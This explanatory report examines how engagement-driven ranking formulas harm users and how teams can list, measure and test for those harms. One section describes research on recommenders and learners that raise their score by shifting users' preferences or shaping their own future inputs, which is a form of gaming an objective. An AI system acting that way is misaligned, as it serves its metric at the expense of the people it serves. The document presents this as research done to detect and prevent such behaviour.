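A bad weight can last for years. Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes in 2017, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, which led the software to show them more such posts. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Managers cut the weight to four in 2018, turned down a larger cut in 2019, and reduced all reactions to 1.5 in 2020. That September they set "angry" to zero.

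Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. This may be because anger had been a small part of the total, at 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes. Facebook also stopped counting one-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

Staff had more trouble with the extra score for posts that people were likely to pass on through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for posts on civic and health topics in spring 2020. An internal plan proposed removing it everywhere, because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of unrest. Zuckerberg was willing to test a broader change but, according to a memo by the manager who briefed him, would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions". Facebook was using that measure to judge repairs to the measure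 itself. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *What are you optimizing for?* that the company had published nothing on whether the change improved anyone's well-being.

### Why more use can accompany lower welfare

Ranking formulas rest on the assumption that people's behaviour reveals what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

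In their model, a user looks at a stream of items and has both impulsive and reflective preferences. If an item appeals to the impulsive preferences, the user moves on to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective preferences take over and the user considers whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

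- v is the average value of an item while the user still has a reason to be there.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the user still has a reason to continue.
- p is the probability that an item sets off the impulse to see one more, which the paper calls "moreishness".

At the start of a visit, users get what they came for. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. From then on the items are worth nothing to them, but they keep going until one fails to set off the impulse. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs them W. Adding the two parts together gives:

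expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user foresees this and stays away. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform can change only the moreishness of its content.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
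| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Viewing doubles while the user's benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. A company that tracked only viewing would see steady growth and then sudden departures, as when heavy users abruptly delete their accounts.

The platform could have reached ten items in a better way. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.9, the user also views ten items, and the benefit is 10. Session length is the same in both cases, so an A/B test that records only session length won't show the difference.

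Engagement is still a good guide under some conditions. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement brings users close to the best possible result. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable on reflection, in which case a little more of it helps. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

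The model is theoretical, and the paper does not fit it to data. It leaves out how past use changes later cravings, which is central to drug addiction. It also seems to overestimate how readily people leave. When all of a student's friends are on TikTok, time spent elsewhere is worth less, so W falls. The student may then keep visiting an app that they would pay to have everyone quit.

Some evidence suggests that feeds depart from what people say they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The study did not measure users' welfare, and some people may be better off for seeing views they dislike. But it suggests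 that replies and reading time are a poor measure of what people want to see.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

Proxies fail in the same way outside social media. American health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that affected millions of patients. The product used each patient's predicted health-care costs as a proxy for illness.

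Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score because the score was based on cost, which doesn't account for unequal access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that this inequality makes White people more likely to seek treatment, so they run up higher costs than equally sick Black people. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

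*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a developer who tested only its accuracy would have passed it. The mistake was choosing to predict costs, and someone could have questioned that choice before writing any code.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of chronic conditions. The new target reduced one measure of bias by 86%, according to Chicago Booth, or by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The later work on detecting bias compared possible targets using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, so developers can check a proxy like this before a full launch. Social media companies have a harder task because, unlike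 chronic conditions in patients' records, users' lost sleep doesn't appear in any app's logs.

### How to make the list

Engineers in the chemical and car industries have listed hazards systematically for decades, and a product team can borrow many of their methods. The team starts by writing out the ranking formula, its weights and the rules that modify its results. It should also list every feature the company is adding to raise the objective. Autoplay and endless scrolling, for example, aren't in any ranking formula, so a team that looked only at the weights would miss them.

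The rules that adjust a post's score need the same attention as the weights used to calculate it. Facebook used to demote a suspect post by halving its score, but in 2019 a data scientist noticed that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion, so they could still reach the top of the feed after their scores were halved.

**Who takes part** matters because, as Stray and colleagues argue, designers notice the problems that affect themselves and their friends, and usually fix problems one at a time, after they have spread. The group needs the engineers who wrote the formula, staff who answer complaints and somebody who knows the relevant medicine, such as a specialist in adolescent sleep. It also needs some of the people affected, including parents, people who make content and people who have quit. Participants can also help make decisions,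 rather than only being consulted. At a food delivery charity that Stray and colleagues describe, drivers, donors, recipients and employees each helped to build a model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on how to allocate deliveries. The resulting system distributed food better, and participants thought it fairer.

The group then asks the same questions about each term or feature in turn. Chemical engineers review a plant in a similar way, going pipe by pipe and asking what would happen with more flow, less flow or flow in the wrong direction.

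| Question | Term | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| What else would raise this number? | Comments | Insults and arguments |
| What do people give up to supply more of it? | Watch time | Sleep, homework, time with friends |
| What if it rises far beyond the plan? | Visits per day | Some users want to stop and can't |
| For whom does it mean something different? | Health-care costs | People with poor access to care look healthier than they are |
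| Who will change their behaviour to earn it? | Reshares | Publishers and parties turn to outrage |
| Whom does it affect outside the product? | Number of users | People who stay away miss invitations |

Published lists can fill gaps afterwards. *Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023) lists six ways recommender systems may cause harm, including personalisation that damages health and features designed to be addictive. Its questions are specific enough to have factual answers, such as whether the platform distinguishes sharing a post in approval from sharing it in disapproval, and how few users account for 10% of all interactions. Broader lists are less useful as prompts. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) cites a taxonomy with five types of harm: representational, allocative, quality of service,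 interpersonal and social systems. A team could work through all five without thinking of teenagers losing sleep.

Each entry should state who would be harmed, how, and through which term of the objective. "Watch time rewards videos that keep 14-year-olds up on school nights" gives a researcher something to measure, while "possible effects on well-being" is too vague.

The team then ranks the entries, since a good session produces far more than anyone can investigate. Engineers often score each hazard from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Suppose a team scores compulsive use 7, 6 and 9, which gives 378, and misleading thumbnails 3, 9 and 3, which gives 81. Scoring for detection is valuable here because it moves harms that are hard to notice up the list. A known weakness of multiplying is that it can rank severe but rare hazards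 too low. A feed that in rare cases encourages self-harm might score 10, 1 and 7, which gives 70 and puts it below the thumbnails. The team therefore needs a separate rule that somebody must investigate any hazard above a certain severity, however rare it seems. The scores are guesses at this stage, and wide disagreement about one is a good reason to collect data on it.

Finally, each hazard needs one named person who is responsible for it. That person writes down what evidence would show the harm, when they will look for it and what they will do if they find it. They need the authority to delay a launch, and their pay should not depend on the objective. If a senior manager rejects a remedy, the list should record who decided and why. Facebook's 2020 decision on reshares was recorded in a memo to colleagues, and the public learned of it only from documents Haugen copied.

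### Would a list have flagged compulsive use?

YouTube could almost certainly have foreseen that making watch time its objective might lead people to watch more than they would later endorse. Stray and colleagues cite research from 2007, five years before YouTube adopted that objective, on people who watched more television than they endorsed in retrospect. Anyone who asked what viewers would give up to watch more would soon have thought of sleep. Google also employed people who could have raised the problem, such as Tristan Harris.

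YouTube could not have learned from the list how many people would be affected or how badly. A list from 2012 would probably also have included "filter bubbles", the worry that recommendations would shut people off from opposing views. Stray and colleagues consider the evidence for that weak. A manager reading that entry and the one on compulsive use could not have known at the time which would prove more serious. The entry on compulsive use would have justified asking a sample of viewers every year whether they could stop when they wanted to, but not going back to clicks.

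A written warning also doesn't ensure that anyone acts. The Facebook employee who worried about the angry emoji was right, but its weight stayed above zero for three years. No one had a duty to check whether the warning was correct.

Lists also turn into boilerplate. European law has required the largest platforms to assess their risks since 2023, and Szymielewicz and Głowacka noted beforehand that each company would choose its own metrics and methods. A company that does so has good reason to be vague, because plaintiffs may later use a precise entry as proof that managers knew about the risk. So the sentence about 14-year-olds on school nights becomes "some users may experience reduced well-being". The remedy becomes a break reminder that the app already has, and a committee replaces the named person. Every statement in the document is still true, but it would be equally true of any other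 company's app, and no result could show that it was wrong.

An outsider can test whether the list is specific to the company by replacing the company's name with a competitor's and checking whether anything in the list becomes false. It also helps if the company links each entry to a particular weight or feature and reviews the entry when that weight or feature changes. Mick found that X changed its weight for "not interested" four times in about four months. At that rate, a list reviewed once a year would mostly describe formulas X no longer used.

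## Choosing measures of harm

A team can measure a hazard on its list once it decides whom to count, what they must have experienced, how badly and over what period. For the entry about 14-year-olds kept up on school nights, the measure could be the share of users aged 13 to 15 who slept less than they wanted on at least three school nights in the past week because they were using the app. Every part of that wording affects the result. Requiring only one night instead of three gives a larger share, and dropping "because they were using the app" adds teenagers who picked up their phones because they could not sleep.

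Compulsive use is harder to count because a company's logs do not directly record a user's trouble stopping or the resulting harm. Researchers have tried to measure it with symptom scales, plain questions about control and regret, signs in usage logs, and the amount people will pay to restrict their own use.

### Asking people

The Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, first published in 2012, has one question for each of six symptoms: thinking about the app a lot, needing to use it more and more, using it to escape a bad mood, failing to cut down, feeling bad without it, and conflict with work or other people. Researchers adapt it to other platforms by changing the platform's name in the questions. In the Instagram version used in *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, students rated from 1 to 5 how often they had experienced each symptom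 in the past 12 months, and a total of 24 or more out of 30 counted as addictive use.

The scale's internal consistency in that study was 0.87 out of 1, so people who scored high on one question tended to score high on the others. That does not show that the cut-off separates people in trouble from enthusiasts. A user who scores 1 on conflict and 5 on every other symptom totals 26 and counts as addicted, although the app hardly ever interferes with the rest of the user's life. A user who scores 5 on failing to cut down and on conflict, and 3 on everything else, is a clearer case of compulsive use but totals 22, which is below the cut-off.

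Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, avoided this problem by requiring evidence of harm as well as a second sign of trouble. The three worked at Facebook and surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018. A respondent counted as having problematic use only after giving at least one answer from each group:

- **Harm:** Facebook hurts their relationships "very much" or their work or school performance "greatly", costs them sleep "very often" or "always", or has a "very negative" impact on their life.
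- **Control or preoccupation:** they have "very little or no control" over their time on Facebook, or are "very" or "extremely" concerned about missing posts.

After weighting the answers by age, gender and time spent, Cheng and colleagues estimated that 3.1% of American users had problematic use. Users under 25 were almost twice as likely to have it as older users. They call 3.1% an upper bound, but it is one only in comparison with stricter definitions. A looser definition would also count someone who "sometimes" loses sleep and has "a little control".

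Regret is simpler to ask about, because users set their own standard and no diagnosis is needed. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) asked about 2,000 American adults whether they used their smartphones too much, too little or the right amount, and how much they would ideally have changed their use. A later summary, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that more than half thought they used their phones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. But regret is easy to express, and people also regret not exercising. Only 19% of the same participants thought their phones made their lives worse.

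### Counting bad experiences

Some hazards are events that people can count. In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran an internal survey of bad experiences. It covered almost 240,000 users, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. The slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, list 22 problems, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to app crashes and too many advertisements. Each person answered questions about five problems chosen at random, saying whether each had happened in the past week, only earlier, or never. According to company notes on an older survey, including the "only earlier" option reduces over-reporting, because people asked only about the past week tend to include earlier events.

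Of all respondents, 51.6% had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about in the past week. This figure counts a crash the same as a threat, so it doesn't measure how many users Instagram harmed. Figures for single problems are more useful, but they depend on which respondents are in the denominator. In October 2021, Arturo Béjar wrote to Zuckerberg that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Béjar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, corrects this to 13%. The first figure covered only teenagers who had reported some bad experience (Béjar, 2023, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*). About 54% of the age group had done so, and 54% of 24.4% is 13%.

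Complaints would have been a far worse measure because, by Béjar's figures, they would have missed about 99% of cases. Of every 10,000 people who had a bad experience, about 100 reported it and two got the content removed.

None of the 22 questions was about compulsive use. The closest was about lack of control over what people saw on Instagram, not over how long they spent there.

### Reading the logs

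Logs cover every user, cost little to collect and do not depend on memory. They are also less affected by people's opinions of the product. In *Mindsets Matter*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2022) found that beliefs about Facebook affected the link between time spent and well-being more when users estimated their time than when the researchers took it from server logs.

Cheng and colleagues matched their survey to four weeks of logs. People with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than similar users, had a larger share of their sessions between midnight and 4 a.m., and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts. They also sent more messages and spent a smaller share of their time in the feed, which does not fit the common view that problematic use means scrolling for hours.

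These differences are real but too small to identify individuals. The gap in time spent is 0.28 standard deviations. If time followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen user with problematic use would spend more time on Facebook than a randomly chosen other user in only 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the share of late-night sessions, the figure is about 55%. Women in the survey spent 16% more time on Facebook than men, yet men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use. Logs are more useful for detecting changes in whole groups. If night-time use among 14-year-olds jumps after a new feature is released, the team knows whom to survey.

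Repeated overrides of a time limit that users set themselves are a more direct sign of trouble, because the users stated an intention and the log records each time they didn't keep to it. But this measure covers only people who set limits, and the count depends on how easy the company makes it to override them.

### Separating habit from lack of self-control

Allcott and colleagues define digital addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance. Either can exist alone. A keen runner, for example, has a habit but may have no wish to break it.

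Their experiment, in spring and summer 2020, tested the two separately. Participants installed software on their Android phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, the economists paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, use was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Without a habit, it should have returned to the control group's level at once.

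The test for self-control involved no payment for using the apps less. A random 60% of participants, chosen independently of the first group, could set daily limits for each app, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. People who always stick to their plans gain nothing from such a limit. Yet 78% of those offered the limits set ones that constrained their use, and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

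The economists also measured how much people valued the limits. Participants chose repeatedly between keeping the limits for three weeks and giving them up for a sum of money, which ranged from $20 down to negative amounts. A few randomly chosen people received what they had picked, so everybody had a reason to answer honestly. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits. Giving up money is stronger evidence than voicing regret, but the price reflects only the problems that people recognise. Somebody who is sure they will stop early tonight will pay nothing for a limit, even if they have failed every night this month. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even just after the researchers reminded them of their recent use.

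A model combines the two effects. Past use builds up a stock of habit, s, which makes the apps more appealing. If x is use in the current period and ρ is the proportion that carries over, then:

next period's s = ρ(s + x)

Temptation raises use (x) today, which strengthens habit (s), which raises use again tomorrow. In a simplified version, temptation directly adds 22 minutes a day, and each extra minute of regular use adds r more minutes through habit. The total is 22 + 22r + 22r² + … = 22/(1 − r). In the economists' full model, the total is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, which would correspond to an r of about 0.54.

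The 22-minute figure comes from observed behaviour, while the 48-minute figure also depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, studied early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The surveys also guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The 31% is the share of time spent that is due to self-control problems, not the share of users who are addicted.

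### The dispute over "addiction"

The main medical manuals have no entry for social media addiction, but the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, includes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization recognises a disorder for gaming. Supporters of the addiction label can cite gambling as a precedent, since it involves no drug and its main features are loss of control and persistence despite harm. Allcott and colleagues argue that these features closely match the two they measured. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), describes serious cases among young patients, with school failure and family problems, and says the lack of agreed criteria makes it difficult to tell excessive use from addiction.

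Cheng and colleagues avoided the word for the same reason. In Christakis (2026), an expert report in the litigation against the platforms, problematic use can be habitual, compulsive or addictive.

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that the label "addiction" misleads social media users about themselves. In their study, described in Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% of 380 American adults who used Instagram at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media contribute to this overestimate. They found 4,383 American articles over three years that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In an experiment with 824 other users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less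 in control of it and blamed both themselves and the app more.

The experiment is good evidence that the word "addiction" changes how people answer questions about control. The evidence that users overestimate their addiction is weaker. Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%, and only 5% of participants substantially agreed that they were addicted. Their average age was 44, so the results may not hold for teenagers. The claim also depends on the symptom scale being more accurate than users' own judgment, which no medical test can confirm. A product team can avoid much of the dispute by asking about lost sleep and failed attempts to stop, without mentioning addiction.

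### Why prevalence estimates differ

Published estimates differ more than tenfold. The table includes figures from *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction*, which surveyed students in Madhya Pradesh, India, and NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, which summarises research on adolescents.

| Source | People | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Asia, on Anderson and Wood | American adults on Instagram | Symptoms indicating a risk of addiction | 2% |
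| Cheng and colleagues | American Facebook users, 2018 | Serious harm, plus little control or strong worry about missing posts | 3.1% |
| NYU Stern | Adolescents | Problematic use | 10% |
| Facebook's internal surveys, reported in 2021 | Facebook users | Compulsive use affecting sleep, work, parenting or relationships | About 12.5% |
| *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* | 720 students aged 18 to 25 | Bergen score of 24 or more | 18.3% |
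| Allcott and colleagues | American adults, 2020 | At least one sign of severe smartphone addiction "often" or "always" | 41% |

Age explains part of the range, but definitions matter at least as much. *Problematic Social Media Use*, an older study, cites rates of 2.8% and 47% from two samples of college students. In *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), notes on one of its own surveys, Meta says that it deliberately chose a wide definition and that questions such as "How often do you find it difficult to manage" your time on Facebook may inflate the result by assuming a difficulty. Both points are fair, but they also mean that a company can make the problem look four times as large, or a quarter of the size, by choosing another questionnaire. A team should therefore settle on its questions before it sees any answers, then use them to track change over time.

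### When most of the people flagged are well

A fixed questionnaire still makes mistakes, and these matter most when the harm is uncommon. Suppose 3% of users truly have compulsive use, and a scale gives the right answer for 90% of affected people and 90% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 970 | 1,240 |
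| Not flagged | 30 | 8,730 | 8,760 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Suppose 3% of 10,000 users have a problem, and a survey scale misclassifies 10% of people, both among those who have the problem and among those who don't. The scale would flag 1,240 users, but only 270 of them, about 22%, would have the problem. There would be more than three false alarms for every real case because the unaffected group is so large. The survey would therefore put the rate at about one user in eight, when the true rate is 3%. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened in Facebook's internal surveys without knowing how often the questions misclassify people.

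False alarms also make changes harder to detect. If the true rate doubled to 6%, the share flagged would rise only from 12.4% to 14.8%. A team that knows the error rates can correct for them. In this example, the true rate is the flagged share minus 0.10, divided by 0.80, which gives 3% and 6%. Estimating the error rates requires comparison with a better test, such as an interview with a clinician, which is difficult without an agreed diagnosis.

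The correction gives a better estimate of the total but does not show which users are affected. If a company locked all flagged users out of its app at midnight, nearly four in five of them would be people who do not have the problem. Giving those 1,240 people a second test, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, would leave 340 flagged, including 243 who are affected. The share of correct flags would rise to 71%, but the two tests together would miss 57 of the 300 affected users.

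### How good measures go wrong

An average can improve while the worst-affected users suffer more. In the Digital Addiction experiment, self-control problems added 48 minutes a day on average, but less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Suppose a redesign cut use by five minutes a day for most people but added half an hour for that 13%. Average use would fall slightly, so the company could report progress. As well as the average, a team needs to track the share of people above some harmful level, with a separate figure for teenagers.

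**Missing answers** can make a survey's estimate of harm too low or too high. Heavy users may skip surveys because they would rather keep scrolling or do not want to admit to a problem. Cheng and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that people who stay up late are more willing to answer. If 3% of users are affected, the survey estimate would be 1.5% if they respond half as often as others and 5.8% if they respond twice as often. The survey also misses people who have quit for good.

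Companies have used this weakness to dismiss unwelcome results. Facebook added a note to one leaked Instagram slide saying that its findings could not be generalised to all users because of non-response, and Adam Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal (2026). The criticism is often correct, but a company can reduce the bias from non-response by using its logs to give more weight to respondents who resemble the people who did not answer, as Cheng and colleagues did for time spent. Weighting fails only when affected people answer at a different rate from unaffected people with similar logs. Phoning a small random sample of those who did not answer would help to check for this.

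**Targets** can make a measure less reliable. Béjar told the Senate that metrics decide how many people work on a problem at Meta and what employees have an incentive to do, and that the company treats an unmeasured problem as if it did not exist. He wants regulators to require goals based on what teenagers experience, with public reports on progress. But people whose pay depends on a number will look for the easiest way to move it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that placebo controls, which do nothing, may still make users more satisfied. A team rewarded for the share of users who feel in control could add placebo controls. A team rewarded for fewer broken time limits could suggest a limit of four hours, and one rewarded for fewer deactivations could hide the deactivation button.

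Béjar is probably right that a measure with no goal would change little at such a company. To guard against shortcuts, the company can set the goal on one measure and have staff outside the product team track a second, which has fixed wording and doesn't affect anyone's pay. If more teenagers say they feel in control but just as many still lose sleep on school nights, the team has probably improved the first measure without helping the teenagers.

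## Testing before release and with long-running comparison groups

Once a team has listed its hazards and chosen how to measure them, it can test a change on more people and for longer at each stage. It can start with simulated users, release the change to a small group, run an A/B test for a few weeks, and then keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old version for months or years. Simulation puts nobody at risk, but it cannot show how the change affects real people, such as whether teenagers lose sleep. A holdout group can reveal these effects, but only after almost everyone else has the new version.

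### Simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed simulating how people would react to a new recommender before anyone uses it. Their concern was systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period, because such a system can raise its score by making users' tastes easier to satisfy. The method has four steps:

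1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences from their history, then uses them to predict the next choice.
2. Connect the new recommender to this model. The recommender offers a list, the model picks an item, and the cycle repeats with the longer history.
3. Repeat the simulation with a recommender that shows items at random. This is a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop with no recommender at all.
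4. Value the chosen items by three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations.

If the items rate highly by users' current preferences but not by either of the other two standards, the recommender has probably changed users' tastes in ways that serve its objective. Carroll and colleagues also used the sum of the three values as a new objective. Ordinary engagement counts only current preferences, so a system could completely change a user's tastes without lowering its score.

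They tested the method on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. Some tastes made these users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain by pushing them towards those tastes. The table compares two recommenders trained entirely in simulation.

| | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three values |
|---|---|---|
| Value by current preferences | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Value by initial preferences | −1.2 | 5.6 |
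| Value by preferences under random recommendations | −1.8 | 4.4 |
| True total | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| Total as estimated by the trained model | 7.2 | 15.2 |

The new objective reduced engagement by about 14% and largely prevented the shift. The last row shows that the model ranked the two recommenders correctly but rated the worse one at about twice its true value. A team could use such an estimate to choose between two recommenders, but not to certify that either is safe. The new objective also discourages welcome changes, such as a liking for jazz that someone picks up from recommendations.

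In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the training method instead. A system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, and designers usually want only better predictions. They built a small game in which a learner cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating loses the learner half a point at that step but adds a full point at the next.

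| Previous move | Points for defecting now | Points for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns more at the current step, but a learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The learner in the test is set to count only the current step, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because training has rewarded it for changing its own future circumstances. A feed algorithm would be doing the equivalent if it showed a user a less clickable post today because that post makes the user easier to predict next week.

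Learners passed the test under ordinary training, except that one common method failed in three of five runs. Learners often failed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In a simulated news service, the outer layer made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The objective was the same throughout, so a review of the ranking formula would not have found the problem. A team therefore needs to repeat this kind of test whenever it changes how it trains the system. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

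Researchers have since begun replacing such hand-built users with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* gives each simulated user a personality and a memory, then compares older and newer types of recommender in the same feedback loop. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) tests six redesigns, including hidden repost and follower counts, on a simulated network designed to be minimal rather than realistic.

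The best evidence that these simulations are predictive comes from comparing them with past experiments. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) simulated the users in 55 old A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, giving each simulated user a daily schedule. The simulation estimated the number of page visits more accurately than earlier simulators did. But page visits measure engagement, not side effects such as lost sleep. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may miss rare events and that its faster version can blur effects such as late-night tiredness, which a team studying lost sleep would need to detect.

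Language models that simulate users also tend to be too cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 0–100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated users rarely became frustrated and gave the agent higher ratings than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites other work showing that simulators hide differences between demographic groups. If simulations of feeds have the same biases, they will tend to underestimate harm, especially among minorities of users. Finding harm in a simulation is still a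 good reason to delay a release, though finding none is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

### A small release with written stopping rules

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to perhaps 0.1% of users, then 1%, then 10%, and checks for problems before each increase. This catches faults that appear quickly and are easy to recognise, such as a broken filter that lets through videos encouraging self-harm.

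The team should write its stopping rules before the first stage. Otherwise, people who have spent months on a feature will decide what counts as a bad result after they have seen the results. Each rule needs a measure, a threshold, a date for each check and the name of someone who can restore the old version without asking permission.

Suppose two in every 10,000 users normally report a certain serious problem each week. The table shows how well two possible rules would work.

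| Users in the stage | Expected reports if nothing has changed | Stop at | Chance of stopping needlessly | Chance of stopping if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 reports | 1.7% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 30 reports | 2.2% | 96% |

The smaller stage would usually miss a doubling in the rate of a side effect. Even if there are no reports during that stage, the true rate could still be substantial by the rule of three. The stage is meant to limit how many people are exposed to a serious fault, so passing it should only allow the team to proceed to the next stage.

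Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A team that checks accumulating results five times, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has about a 14% chance of at least one. That may be acceptable when checking for a severe hazard, because pausing needlessly for a few days does less harm than missing a fault that could kill people. It is less acceptable when deciding that a product is beneficial. A team can therefore require stronger evidence to claim success than to stop.

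### Short A/B tests and the number of people they need

A short A/B test can detect much smaller effects than a staged release, if enough people take part. The number depends on two choices. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it does exist. If p₁ is the share of people harmed under the old version and p₂ the share under the new one, each group needs roughly

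n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise in harm from 3.0% to 3.1% requires an n of about 464,000 answers in each group.

| Rise in harm | Answers needed per group | Extra people harmed among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% to 3.1% | 464,000 | 100,000 |
| 3.0% to 3.3% | 53,000 | 300,000 |
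| 3.0% to 3.5% | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 3.0% to 4.0% | 5,300 | 1,000,000 |

A test with 20,000 answers per group is large by the standards of most research, but it would probably miss a change that harms 100,000 people. Errors in the questionnaire make such a change even harder to detect. If the questionnaire misclassifies 10% of people, as in the earlier example of a symptom scale, and the share of people actually harmed rises from 3.0% to 3.1%, the share flagged rises only from 12.40% to 12.48%. Detecting that difference takes about 2.7 million answers per group.

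Asking the people most likely to be affected helps far more than asking everyone. Suppose the whole rise occurs among teenagers, who make up 5% of users. Their rate would then go from 3% to 5%, which a team could detect with about 1,500 teenagers in each group. The team can use the hazard list to decide whom to ask.

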